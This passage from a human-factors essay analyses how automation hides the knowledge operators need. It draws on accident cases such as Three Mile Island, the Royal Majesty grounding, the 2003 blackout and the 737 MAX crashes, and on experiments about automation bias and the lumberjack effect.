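The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the map on the main console looked normal throughout and showed the ship on its planned track. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room behind the bridge. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot on a paper chart, but every watch officer testified that he had not seen the letters.

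The ship had two checks that should have exposed the error, but neither compared the GPS position with an independent one. The autopilot sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning position. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed almost exactly. The hourly plotting had the same weakness, because the officers copied the receiver's estimate onto paper and compared it with a map drawn from that estimate.

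Another radio navigation receiver on board, a Loran-C, was giving the correct position when the ship grounded. If the officers had compared the two receivers regularly, they should have noticed the growing gap between their positions and could have corrected the course. The depth alarm could also have warned them, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero metres.

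Several design decisions kept the crew from finding out that the cable was faulty. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid but still label them as GPS data. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not expect dead-reckoned positions under that label and did not program the autopilot to check the mark. The installer left the receiver's external alarm unconnected. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects, would probably have revealed these weaknesses. A decision ladder probably would not have revealed them unless the designer had also drawn one for deciding whether to trust the receiver.

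### The system state: Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It failed to close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed, and for over two hours they did not know that the reactor was losing coolant through it.

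In terms of the decision ladder, the operators at Three Mile Island had many observations but misidentified the system state. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding water. The operators had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a set level, and they feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was left without water and was severely damaged.

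The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow. An operator who knew that coolant was escaping would have had a strong reason to leave the pumps alone and close the block valve, a second valve behind the stuck one. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, without serious consequences. But that reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and its operators had also wrongly interfered with the emergency water, so the case is better evidence for the value of closing the block valve than for the value of good information.

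The light worked as designed. The Commission noted that the plant's owners had added it after the valve stuck open in an earlier incident, about a year before the accident. They had recognised that operators needed to know about the valve, but the light they installed showed the command sent to the valve rather than its position.

### The cause behind a forecast: Hurricane Isaias, 2026

An instrument that measured the valve's position would have given operators at Three Mile Island the information they lacked. For some AI systems, nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent. Forecasters following Hurricane Isaias could see the track the DeepMind model predicted, but they had no explanation of what would steer the storm to the Florida Panhandle, and they still had none when it arrived there.

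As far as the published accounts show, nobody made a mistake because of this. Knowing the cause would have helped forecasters decide earlier whether to trust this model or the conventional ones, and they could have checked it against aircraft and satellite measurements as the storm developed. The model's design hides this knowledge state, if the model contains it at all, and maintenance would not make it visible.

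The case ended well, but if Isaias had hit Louisiana, as the conventional models first predicted, the forecasters might have faced an inquiry into why they trusted a model they could not explain.

AI can also remove knowledge lower on the ladder. Skraaning and Jamieson mention a case that Cummings described in a commentary on their work. An AI vision system discarded sensor information because it did not match the expected input. A person relying on the system's output would have lost an observation even though the sensors were working, so an alarm for sensor failure would not have helped.

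### The consequences: the Midwest grid, 2003

During the Ohio blackout, operators in a second control room lost a different knowledge state. They worked at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which was responsible for monitoring the reliability of FirstEnergy's network and others around it. One MISO program, a state estimator, combined measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. Another used that picture to calculate what would happen if a particular line or power plant failed. Together, the programs could support the ladder's interpretation step by showing operators whether the grid would survive losing one more line.

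At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs to fix this, and by 13:07 had good results from both programs. The analyst then forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected at 14:02 and no data link updated its status. When an engineer asked about that line, a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. Both programs were running normally again by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

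The Task Force treats the programs as effectively out of service for almost four hours. Its simulations show that after 15:05, FirstEnergy's network could no longer withstand certain further losses without overloading other lines beyond their emergency limits. If the programs had been working, MISO could have warned FirstEnergy of this about an hour before the cascade. FirstEnergy had not identified the risk itself, and did not routinely do that kind of analysis.

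MISO's staff had some of the relevant information. A run at around 15:00 listed several hundred potential problems, some of them on FirstEnergy's network. MISO's alarms also registered switches opening there, but an operator had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and the staff missed them. A person's slip and a missing data link hid the consequences, and the design of the alarms made it harder for staff to find out another way.

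### Trend and effort: autopilots that hold on

An operator who controls something by hand can feel it becoming harder to control. An autopilot can remove that feeling while it compensates for the problem. The aircraft stays steady, and the pilots may not know how much more the autopilot can correct. Rasmussen's ladder has no separate step for this knowledge. It belongs with observation, specifically observation of how much the automation is correcting and how that amount is changing.

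In February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost thrust. The other engines pulled the aircraft to one side. The autopilot kept countering the pull, but it could not use the rudder, as a pilot normally would. The captain left the autopilot engaged while the crew dealt with the engine. Within minutes the aircraft rolled over and dived, and the captain regained stable flight only at 9,500 feet. The dive seriously injured two of the 274 people aboard. The NTSB found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, according to findings reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*.

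The instruments still showed the aircraft's speed and attitude, and the NTSB named the captain's failure to monitor them as part of the probable cause. But the instruments did not directly show how close the autopilot was to its limit. A captain who knew that could have disconnected the autopilot earlier and used the rudder while the aircraft was still easy to control.

Some pilots have found their own way to get this knowledge back. AINonline's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009) describes a Comair turboprop flying through icing conditions in March 2001. As it slowed, the autopilot kept adjusting the trim to hold the nose up, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft dropped from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots recovered. Investigators learned that Comair's pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot turning it. Designers can take a workaround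 like this as good evidence that the display lacks something operators need.

Another Comair aircraft of the same type had crashed near Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997, killing all 29 people aboard. As the aircraft turned left, the autopilot moved the control wheel to the right to limit the roll, but the roll kept increasing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*. When the autopilot disconnected itself, the aircraft rolled much further and dived. The pilots had probably not noticed any significant ice, according to the NTSB findings in the FAA's *Comair Findings*. They therefore didn't know the cause of the trouble and lacked one of the cues that might have led them to it.

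The 1994 crash near Roselawn, Indiana, is weaker evidence of masking, though writers on automation often cite it. American Eagle flight 4184 had been circling in freezing drizzle, and a ridge of ice had formed on its wings beyond the reach of the de-icing equipment. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* reports that the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, began to move by themselves at 15:57:33. About half a second later they swung sharply and the autopilot disconnected. The crash killed all 68 people aboard. Hand flying might have revealed a change in handling earlier, but the recorded upset was so sudden that the autopilot had little time to mask it.

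The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later banned autopilot use on aircraft with similar controls when pilots see signs of severe icing, because the autopilot "may mask tactile cues". The NTSB went further and recommended that turboprop pilots fly by hand whenever they are in icing conditions, except during short periods of high workload. Flying by hand lets pilots feel these cues again, but it gives them more work in bad weather.

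### The action: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It used only one sensor at a time and acted when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

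Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could see its effects because wheels beside their knees turned whenever the tail moved. But they did not know what was moving the tail, or that it would start moving again seconds after they corrected it. They were also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The captain countered the software more than 20 times during the flight, which lasted about 12 minutes.

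A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and continued to Jakarta. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they recognised that the tail was moving when it should not, and that was enough to choose the right action. This is encouraging for designers, because operators may not need to understand software if they can see what it is doing and know how to stop it.

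Although Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian crash, knowing about it did not give the crew a workable way to regain control. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The trouble began when a faulty sensor gave the software a false reading. The software responded as its designers had specified, but the design hid from the pilots what was acting on the aircraft. Skraaning and Jamieson report that the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods trace the accidents to hidden dependencies within the control software and to bad inputs reaching automation that had a great deal of authority.

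### Dekker's objection

Dekker has argued for years against explaining accidents by listing what the crew "failed to notice", which would be easy to do with these cases. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he calls a "loss of situation awareness" a judgement made afterwards, which means only that investigators now know more than the people involved knew then. In hindsight, anyone can show that "there was more in the world than there was in the mind". The operator had to deal with all the signals without knowing, as the investigator now does, which ones mattered.

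He also thinks the explanation is circular. Borrowing from John Flach, he argues that people cite complacency to explain why an operator lost situation awareness, then cite that loss as evidence of complacency.

Dekker worries mainly about what happens to people who are said to have "lost situation awareness." He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost it and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. Once awareness becomes a professional's duty to others, lacking it starts to look like a breach of that duty. He fears that researchers who set out to trace errors to equipment design have given lawyers a new way to blame the operator.

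The Task Force lists "inadequate situational awareness" among the causes of the 2003 blackout. The NTSB puts the *Royal Majesty* officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, though it also names the design of the bridge system and the company's training. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that set reliability standards for the grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looks for causes in the decisions of individuals, groups and organisations. That at least includes managers and whoever decided how to maintain the software, but readers could also take it as a reason to pay less attention to the machine.

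Investigators with the same recordings can also reach different conclusions. After Roselawn, the NTSB attributed the crash to a sudden reversal of the forces on the ailerons, to which the aircraft was susceptible. French investigators, whose country had built the aircraft, emphasised improper crew procedures and a lack of oversight by air traffic control. According to the FAA account, the NTSB later deleted a sentence saying that the crew's conversations with a flight attendant had not contributed to the accident.

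Dekker's objection does not apply to every claim in these cases. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position, regardless of what any operator was thinking, and an engineer could have confirmed this from the wiring before the accident. The same is true of the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm, which compared one dead-reckoning position with another. Such claims describe what information the equipment provided, which is all a designer needs to know to fix the equipment.

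Claims about what people knew are less secure. Some are supported by records from the time, such as the recorded calls in which FirstEnergy's operator dismissed AEP's report, but others rest on memory. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, when the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track. If the Loran-C was working, as the NTSB believed, he cannot have compared the positions properly.

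The weakest claims are about what would have happened if somebody had known. Engineers can calculate with some confidence that more water would have saved the reactor core, but not whether a better light would have led those operators, with over 100 alarms sounding, to leave the pumps running. Accident reports also give little evidence of how often automation hides a knowledge state without harm, or how many accidents it prevents. The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system, for example, had worked reliably for years before the cable came loose.

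The cases are therefore a much better basis for an equipment checklist than for judging the people who used the equipment. Asking whether an operator *could* have known something, given the display and the time available, avoids most of Dekker's criticism, but not all of it, because accidents still determine which questions are on the list.

### A checklist of losable knowledge states

None of these investigations centred on the top of the ladder, where operators weigh goals and trade-offs. This may be because losses there seldom cause accidents, or because a flight recorder can't show that nobody considered a trade-off. The table includes these losses, using the invented ambulance example. A designer can ask each question about every step that the software will take over, first assuming that everything works and then that the software or its data has failed.

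| Knowledge state | Case | What hid it | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: something needs attention | FirstEnergy, about 90 minutes | A fault, in a design with no alarm for it | If the alarms stopped working, how would the operator find out? |
| Observations: what the readings are and where they come from | *Royal Majesty*, about 34 hours | A design that barely signalled a fault | Does the main display change when measured data gives way to an estimate? Are the checks independent? |
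| System state: what is wrong | Three Mile Island, over 2 hours | Design | Does the indicator measure the thing itself or only the command sent to it? |
| Cause: why the computer expects this | Hurricane Isaias, up to landfall and after | Design | If the software can't give a reason, what can the operator check its answer against? |
| Consequences: what could happen next | MISO, almost 4 hours | A program left switched off and a missing data link | Can the operator see when the prediction last ran and what it assumed? |
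| Goals and trade-offs: what the choice gives up | "Send ambulance 7" (invented) | Design | Does the screen show what the recommendation costs and which goal it serves? |
| Trend and effort: how hard the automation is working | China Airlines 006, a few minutes | Design | Can the operator see how much correction the automation is making and how much it has left? |
| Action: what the automation is doing | Lion Air 610, until the crash | Design, after a sensor fault | Can the operator tell what is acting, whether it will act again and how to stop it? |

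## How missing knowledge states lead to worse decisions

Experimenters test whether missing knowledge changes decisions by giving similar groups different amounts of computer help with the same problem, then making the help wrong or taking it away. Most record what people decide, but fewer find out what people knew. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether someone who decided badly lacked a knowledge state or had it and misjudged its importance.

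A hidden knowledge state can lead to a worse decision in at least five ways. These often occur together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### A hidden state raises no question

An operator who does not know that something is missing has no reason to look for it. According to Rasmussen, conscious reasoning starts with doubt about the last knowledge state. A definite instruction such as "Send ambulance 7" raises no such doubt, so the dispatcher has no reason to ask about roads or cover.

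People's own shortcuts can keep them from asking questions in the same way. In earlier work on electronics technicians, Rasmussen noticed a "point of no return". Once a reading pointed to a part of the equipment that the technicians had a familiar routine for searching, they switched to that routine and ignored hints in the same reading that could have shortened the search.

He added that in a process plant, an operator who makes this kind of mistake usually omits the right task and carries out another in its place, so the plant has two problems at once. At Three Mile Island, for example, coolant was already escaping through the stuck valve when the operators cut the flow of emergency water.

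Rasmussen gave such mistakes as examples of what his model predicted, and wrote that only detailed analysis of real events could show how much they mattered. The 2003 blackout partly supports him, since FirstEnergy's operators saw no reason to check their network when no alarms appeared. But one operator dismissed a neighbouring company's warning, so a hint of uncertainty may not be enough if everything else in the control room looks normal.

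### Facts that only the person knows

Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as the dispatcher's radio message about Mill Road. That information affects the decision only if something reminds the operator of it at the right moment, and a recommendation that doesn't show the route won't remind them.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on planning flights around bad weather. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, work through the same four simulated flights. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

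In the simplest version, the pilot drew every route on a map, from one navigation point to the next, and the computer calculated the time, fuel and best altitudes. In another, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The most automated version had both features and also displayed a recommended route as soon as the flight began. All three gave access to the same weather information.

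The program treated weather forecasts as certain, a weakness the researchers had deliberately left in. On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have merged, so the pilot had to consider a risk that the program could not take into account.

| Number of pilots out of ten who | Drew every route | Could ask for a route | Got a route automatically |
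|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: chose the route the computer favoured, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Flight 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states in its summary that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is accurate, but it compares four of ten pilots with one of ten. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten.

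The first flight gives firmer evidence, although every route the pilots chose on it was reasonable. Most pilots who drew their own route stayed further from the storm, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a choice pilots faced while drawing, when they had to either turn towards their destination or carry on past the storm. To choose, they had to zoom in on the map, where they saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. They then started talking about what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted.

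Of the 20 pilots who could get a complete route from the computer, 18 looked at it on a map of the whole country and decided it seemed fine. They had the same weather data as the other pilots and presumably knew just as well that forecasts can be wrong, but they never had to make the small decision that reminded the others of this. On a decision ladder, accepting the computer's route would bypass the knowledge state "the storm may come closer than forecast", even though no information had disappeared from the program.

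Layton and colleagues call it shallow to say that these pilots trusted the computer too much, and the third flight supports them. The pilots who automatically received the bad route explored more alternatives than the other groups. Several worked out a western route but rejected it solely because they found moderate turbulence late in the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

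Drawing every route by hand caused pilots to miss other things. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots using this method went south around a storm, into headwinds. Their routes took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern route. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. On the third flight, one went all the way around the weather to the east and used 24% more fuel than necessary. Operators who do every step themselves can still miss a knowledge state, especially when they have to compare many options and the information is spread over many displays.

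The experiment partly measured what the pilots knew. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded which displays they opened. But nobody asked each pilot how likely the storm was to move, and a pilot who didn't mention the storm moving may still have considered it.

Layton and colleagues also admit that they did not predict the result of the first flight. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised that this would matter when the computer's route was reasonable. They concluded that designers need to work through what users would think and do in particular scenarios, as well as make general predictions about a design. Designers using a decision ladder need to do this too, because they may correctly identify a shortcut and still not see when it will change a decision.

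### Answers without their grounds

An operator who receives only an answer has little basis for accepting or refusing it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. She pointed out that companies often give a decision to a computer because it can consider more factors than a person can, more quickly and precisely. The person supervising it therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Bainbridge asked how the supervisor is supposed to know which decisions to accept if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

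In practice, operators often accept the computer's advice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes automation bias as including both failing to look for contrary evidence and disregarding it. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an operator follows the computer's wrong advice. In an error of omission, an operator fails to act because the computer did not raise an alert.

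Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a set of simple gauges while also doing a tracking task, and an automated aid told them what to do. When the aid was wrong, 39 of the 40 participants made errors of commission by following it, although they could have checked other information that contradicted it. The result does not show what these participants knew. Some may never have looked at the gauges, while others may have looked but believed the aid. A designer would need to know which happened, because a clearer gauge does not help somebody who isn't looking at it.

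A later experiment by the same group suggests that some people could have done better with the information they had. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a simulated flight made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability probably encourages people to check, but this only works if they have the information they need to do so. It would not help the ambulance dispatcher, whose screen does not show the driving times.

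Time pressure makes it even harder for operators to refuse a computer's recommendation. In Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Cummings, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often incorrect. They had the formal authority to veto it, but very little chance to learn whether they should. They also lacked training on a very complex system, so the short time limit was only one possible cause.

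Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that told them about the ice, and nine had a display that told them how to respond to it. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the aircraft when they were accurate, but when the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greater with the display that gave instructions.

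This is good evidence that a wrong answer does more harm when automation bypasses more of the ladder. A pilot who sees a report about ice still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the report doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. But Sarter and Schroeder measured how well pilots flew, so this explanation is an inference. Their results also show that displaying a knowledge state does not guarantee that the operator ends up with a correct one, since wrong information about ice did harm too.

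Some operators redo the computer's work instead of relying on its answer. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. An answer shown without the reasons for it can therefore make performance worse even when the operator does not trust it.

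Accepting the computer's answer is also often sensible. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, a person who always accepts its answer will usually do better than one who overrules it on a hunch. But to recognise the one wrong answer, which is difficult, the operator needs some of the knowledge states that led to it.

### Catching up under time pressure

When automation fails or reaches its limits, the operator has to take over a decision that is already under way. Bainbridge argues that an operator who has been controlling a plant by hand remembers its latest readings and also the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which will be useful for the next ones. This knowledge takes time to build. She notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing.

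Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such period. They have to make their first decisions with very little information, just when something has probably gone wrong. The trend-following share trader described earlier would be in this position.

Even a simple fact can be hard to work out under pressure. In 1988 the US Navy warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Cummings reports that the ship's controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show how the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to subtract altitudes recorded at different times, in their heads, on paper or on a calculator, while in combat. They were not taking over from failed automation, but operators who do take over often have to make similar calculations.

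Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The amount of automation ranged from none to full control by the program. When the program failed, people who had been using more automation took longer to make decisions on their own.

Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation, so their experiment measured what people knew as well as how they performed. Those who had worked with more automation understood the situation less well, although they had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these people had passively received decisions instead of working them out. On the ladder, this would mean they had the observations but had not formed the states that depend on them.

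The harm from missing knowledge depends on how fast the system changes. Bainbridge points out that if a plant can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, even a fully informed operator could not respond in time, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. Missing knowledge does the most harm between these extremes, when only a prepared operator could act in time. Bainbridge suggests that thoroughly practised emergency responses can sometimes give the operator a little more time.

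### Skills that fade

A designer can put missing information back on the screen, but operators may still be unable to use it. Seeing that 40 units are flowing in and 32 are flowing out is little help to an operator who has forgotten or never learned what an imbalance means.

Bainbridge describes this first for manual control. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may now control the plant like a beginner. The loss of skill also makes it harder to know the state of the plant. If the output starts to swing after operators take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was clumsy.

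Bainbridge makes a similar argument about reasoning. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who used to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Some operators seem to have felt the loss. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch it to manual.

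Monitoring does little to maintain these skills. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Companies sometimes ask operators to keep a written log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plotting on the *Royal Majesty* did not alert its officers either.

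Rasmussen was more optimistic about automation. He thought that automating routine work could make operators more reliable, because they would develop fewer of the habitual leaps that mislead people in unusual situations. They might also be better able to keep up their basic knowledge of the plant if they did other meaningful technical work instead. The two views are compatible, since a technician who spends the freed time tracing faults will probably retain much more than one who watches a screen. But this benefit depends on somebody providing the other work, and Bainbridge observes that designers tend to leave operators with whatever tasks they couldn't automate.

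Both arguments rest mainly on observation of industrial work. The experiments in this section are too short to settle the matter. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study spent about three hours with the program, half of it in training. That was long enough to affect how they approached a problem but far too short to weaken skills built over years of flying.

### Does more automation reduce awareness?

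If these mechanisms are common, people who use more automation should generally know less about what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. A system counted as more automated if the computer did more of a given step or also took over later steps, such as choosing an action. They then calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell as automation increased. A score of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent trend.

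| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the clearest examples, with a score of −0.84 both for situation awareness and for performance after the failure.

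The result for awareness is much less clear. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, showed no trend in four, and rose in two. The average was only just statistically significant. The scores also don't reflect the size of an effect, because any difference that was not significant counted as a tie.

The meta-analysis is also better evidence about how well people performed than about what they knew. Some of the 11 experiments questioned people about the situation, but others inferred a lack of awareness from errors, such as following wrong advice. Missing knowledge may well cause such errors, but the errors aren't independent evidence that the knowledge was missing.

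It also found a much steeper drop in performance after a breakdown, with a score of −0.90, when the more automated system chose or carried out actions as well as analysing information. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team conducted both. A rule that computers should analyse but not decide fits Sarter and Schroeder's results on icing and may be right, but it is less certain than the score of −0.90 could easily lead designers to think.

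Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to experienced operators doing realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Three of these measured awareness, and none found that it changed with the amount of automation. Only Sarter and Schroeder's experiment found that more automation improved routine performance, and one found the opposite. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems have little reason to rely on it.

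*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant, with four degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased. More automation did not make crews cope worse with failures, but it did not reduce their workload either.

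Four researchers who support the lumberjack effect, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the automation in the experiment, a computerised procedure system that helped crews deal with a faulty valve, never failed. It would be unsurprising if more help from a working system did no harm. They also point out that there were only eight crews, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance when automation fails.

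Their most relevant objection is to the awareness measure. After each scenario, crews rated how important various plant measurements had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know the actual state of a valve. Asking after the scenario also gives crews time to work out what they did not understand when they needed to.

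The small number of crews is a less convincing reason to dismiss the whole result. A small sample could explain why the experiment found no effect on how crews handled the fault, but not why it found a rise in awareness, which was large by the usual statistical standards. But the crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because the feeling did not show up in performance, while Wickens and colleagues thought experienced operators' opinions deserved more weight.

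The evidence both for and against the lumberjack effect is weaker than the conclusions drawn from it suggest. Most of the supporting experiments used students and simple tasks. Those that seem to contradict the effect used realistic tasks, but some had so few participants that they could easily have missed it. One had six, and another had three for each level of automation. Neither set of experiments has shown what licensed operators know when a system they rely on gives them a wrong answer.

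The two sets of results might also both be right. Automation frees attention, and operators may know more about the plant if they use that attention to study it, but less if they have to use it for other tasks. The crews in the nuclear simulator had one main job, whereas in a real control room a manager might respond to lighter workloads by giving each operator more equipment to supervise.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. This makes it reasonable to worry about lost awareness, but it does not show that the loss causes worse performance, because more skilled operators might simply have better awareness and also perform better. A general awareness score also does not show whether a person had the particular knowledge state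 that a decision required.

### When one aid helps people check another

A recent experiment suggests that the amount of automation may matter less than whether operators still have something to check it against. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which participants had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. One aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, another automated more of the task, and the researchers varied which aids failed.

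When the more automated aid failed but the highlighting was still reliable, the highlighting helped people notice the failure. It showed them which aircraft to worry about, an earlier knowledge state on the ladder, and they could use that to question the later answer. Designers can therefore sometimes offset the harm done by a shortcut by adding a second, simpler aid.

But when the highlighting failed, more people missed the failure. The researchers suspect that participants had come to depend on it to direct their attention. If so, they treated an aircraft without a highlight as safe, much as the lack of alarms reassured FirstEnergy's operators.

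The experiment measured whether people detected failures, not what they knew about each aircraft, so the explanation is unconfirmed. To test it, researchers could pause the task and ask participants about aircraft that the aid had not highlighted. If people knew much less about those aircraft, the highlighting would have hidden some knowledge states while making others easier to see.

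## Deciding which knowledge states must stay visible

If designers put every bypassed state back on the screen, operators would have to redo much of the work that the software had taken over. So the designer has to decide which of these states the operator needs. When Cummings and Guerlain discuss the Tomahawk, they rely on three questions without setting them out as a list:

- Does a later step that a person performs use the knowledge state?
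- Would the operator need it in an unanticipated situation?
- Does the operator hold facts that would change it?

Because the operator remains responsible for the decision, a designer should also ask whether the operator must answer for it.

The question about later steps is the easiest to answer from a ladder, but a designer who asked only this question could justify hiding every knowledge state by automating every step. The automated search for missiles passes because the controller's next step needs only the list of candidates. If the software also took over that step, no person would need even the list.

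The question about unanticipated situations has the opposite weakness, because almost any fact could matter in some emergency. Cummings and Guerlain narrow it by the kind of work, accepting high levels of automation for rigid tasks where the system is unlikely to fail, but not where outside conditions keep changing. It also helps to separate the information operators need in order to notice that the software has gone wrong from the information they need after taking over. They must have the first while everything still seems normal, but can look up the second later if they have time.

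The designer can find facts that only the operator holds by using the list, made during mapping, of what the computer cannot receive. For each item, the designer asks which knowledge state it would change.

Responsibility can move from one person to another. If an ambulance service makes a manager responsible for setting the rule that keeps districts covered, and for its results, the dispatcher may not need to weigh cover on every call. But the manager then needs to know how often the rule leaves a district without an ambulance. Problems start when the service holds the dispatcher responsible for cover without ensuring that anyone has the knowledge needed to manage it.

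### The ambulance table again

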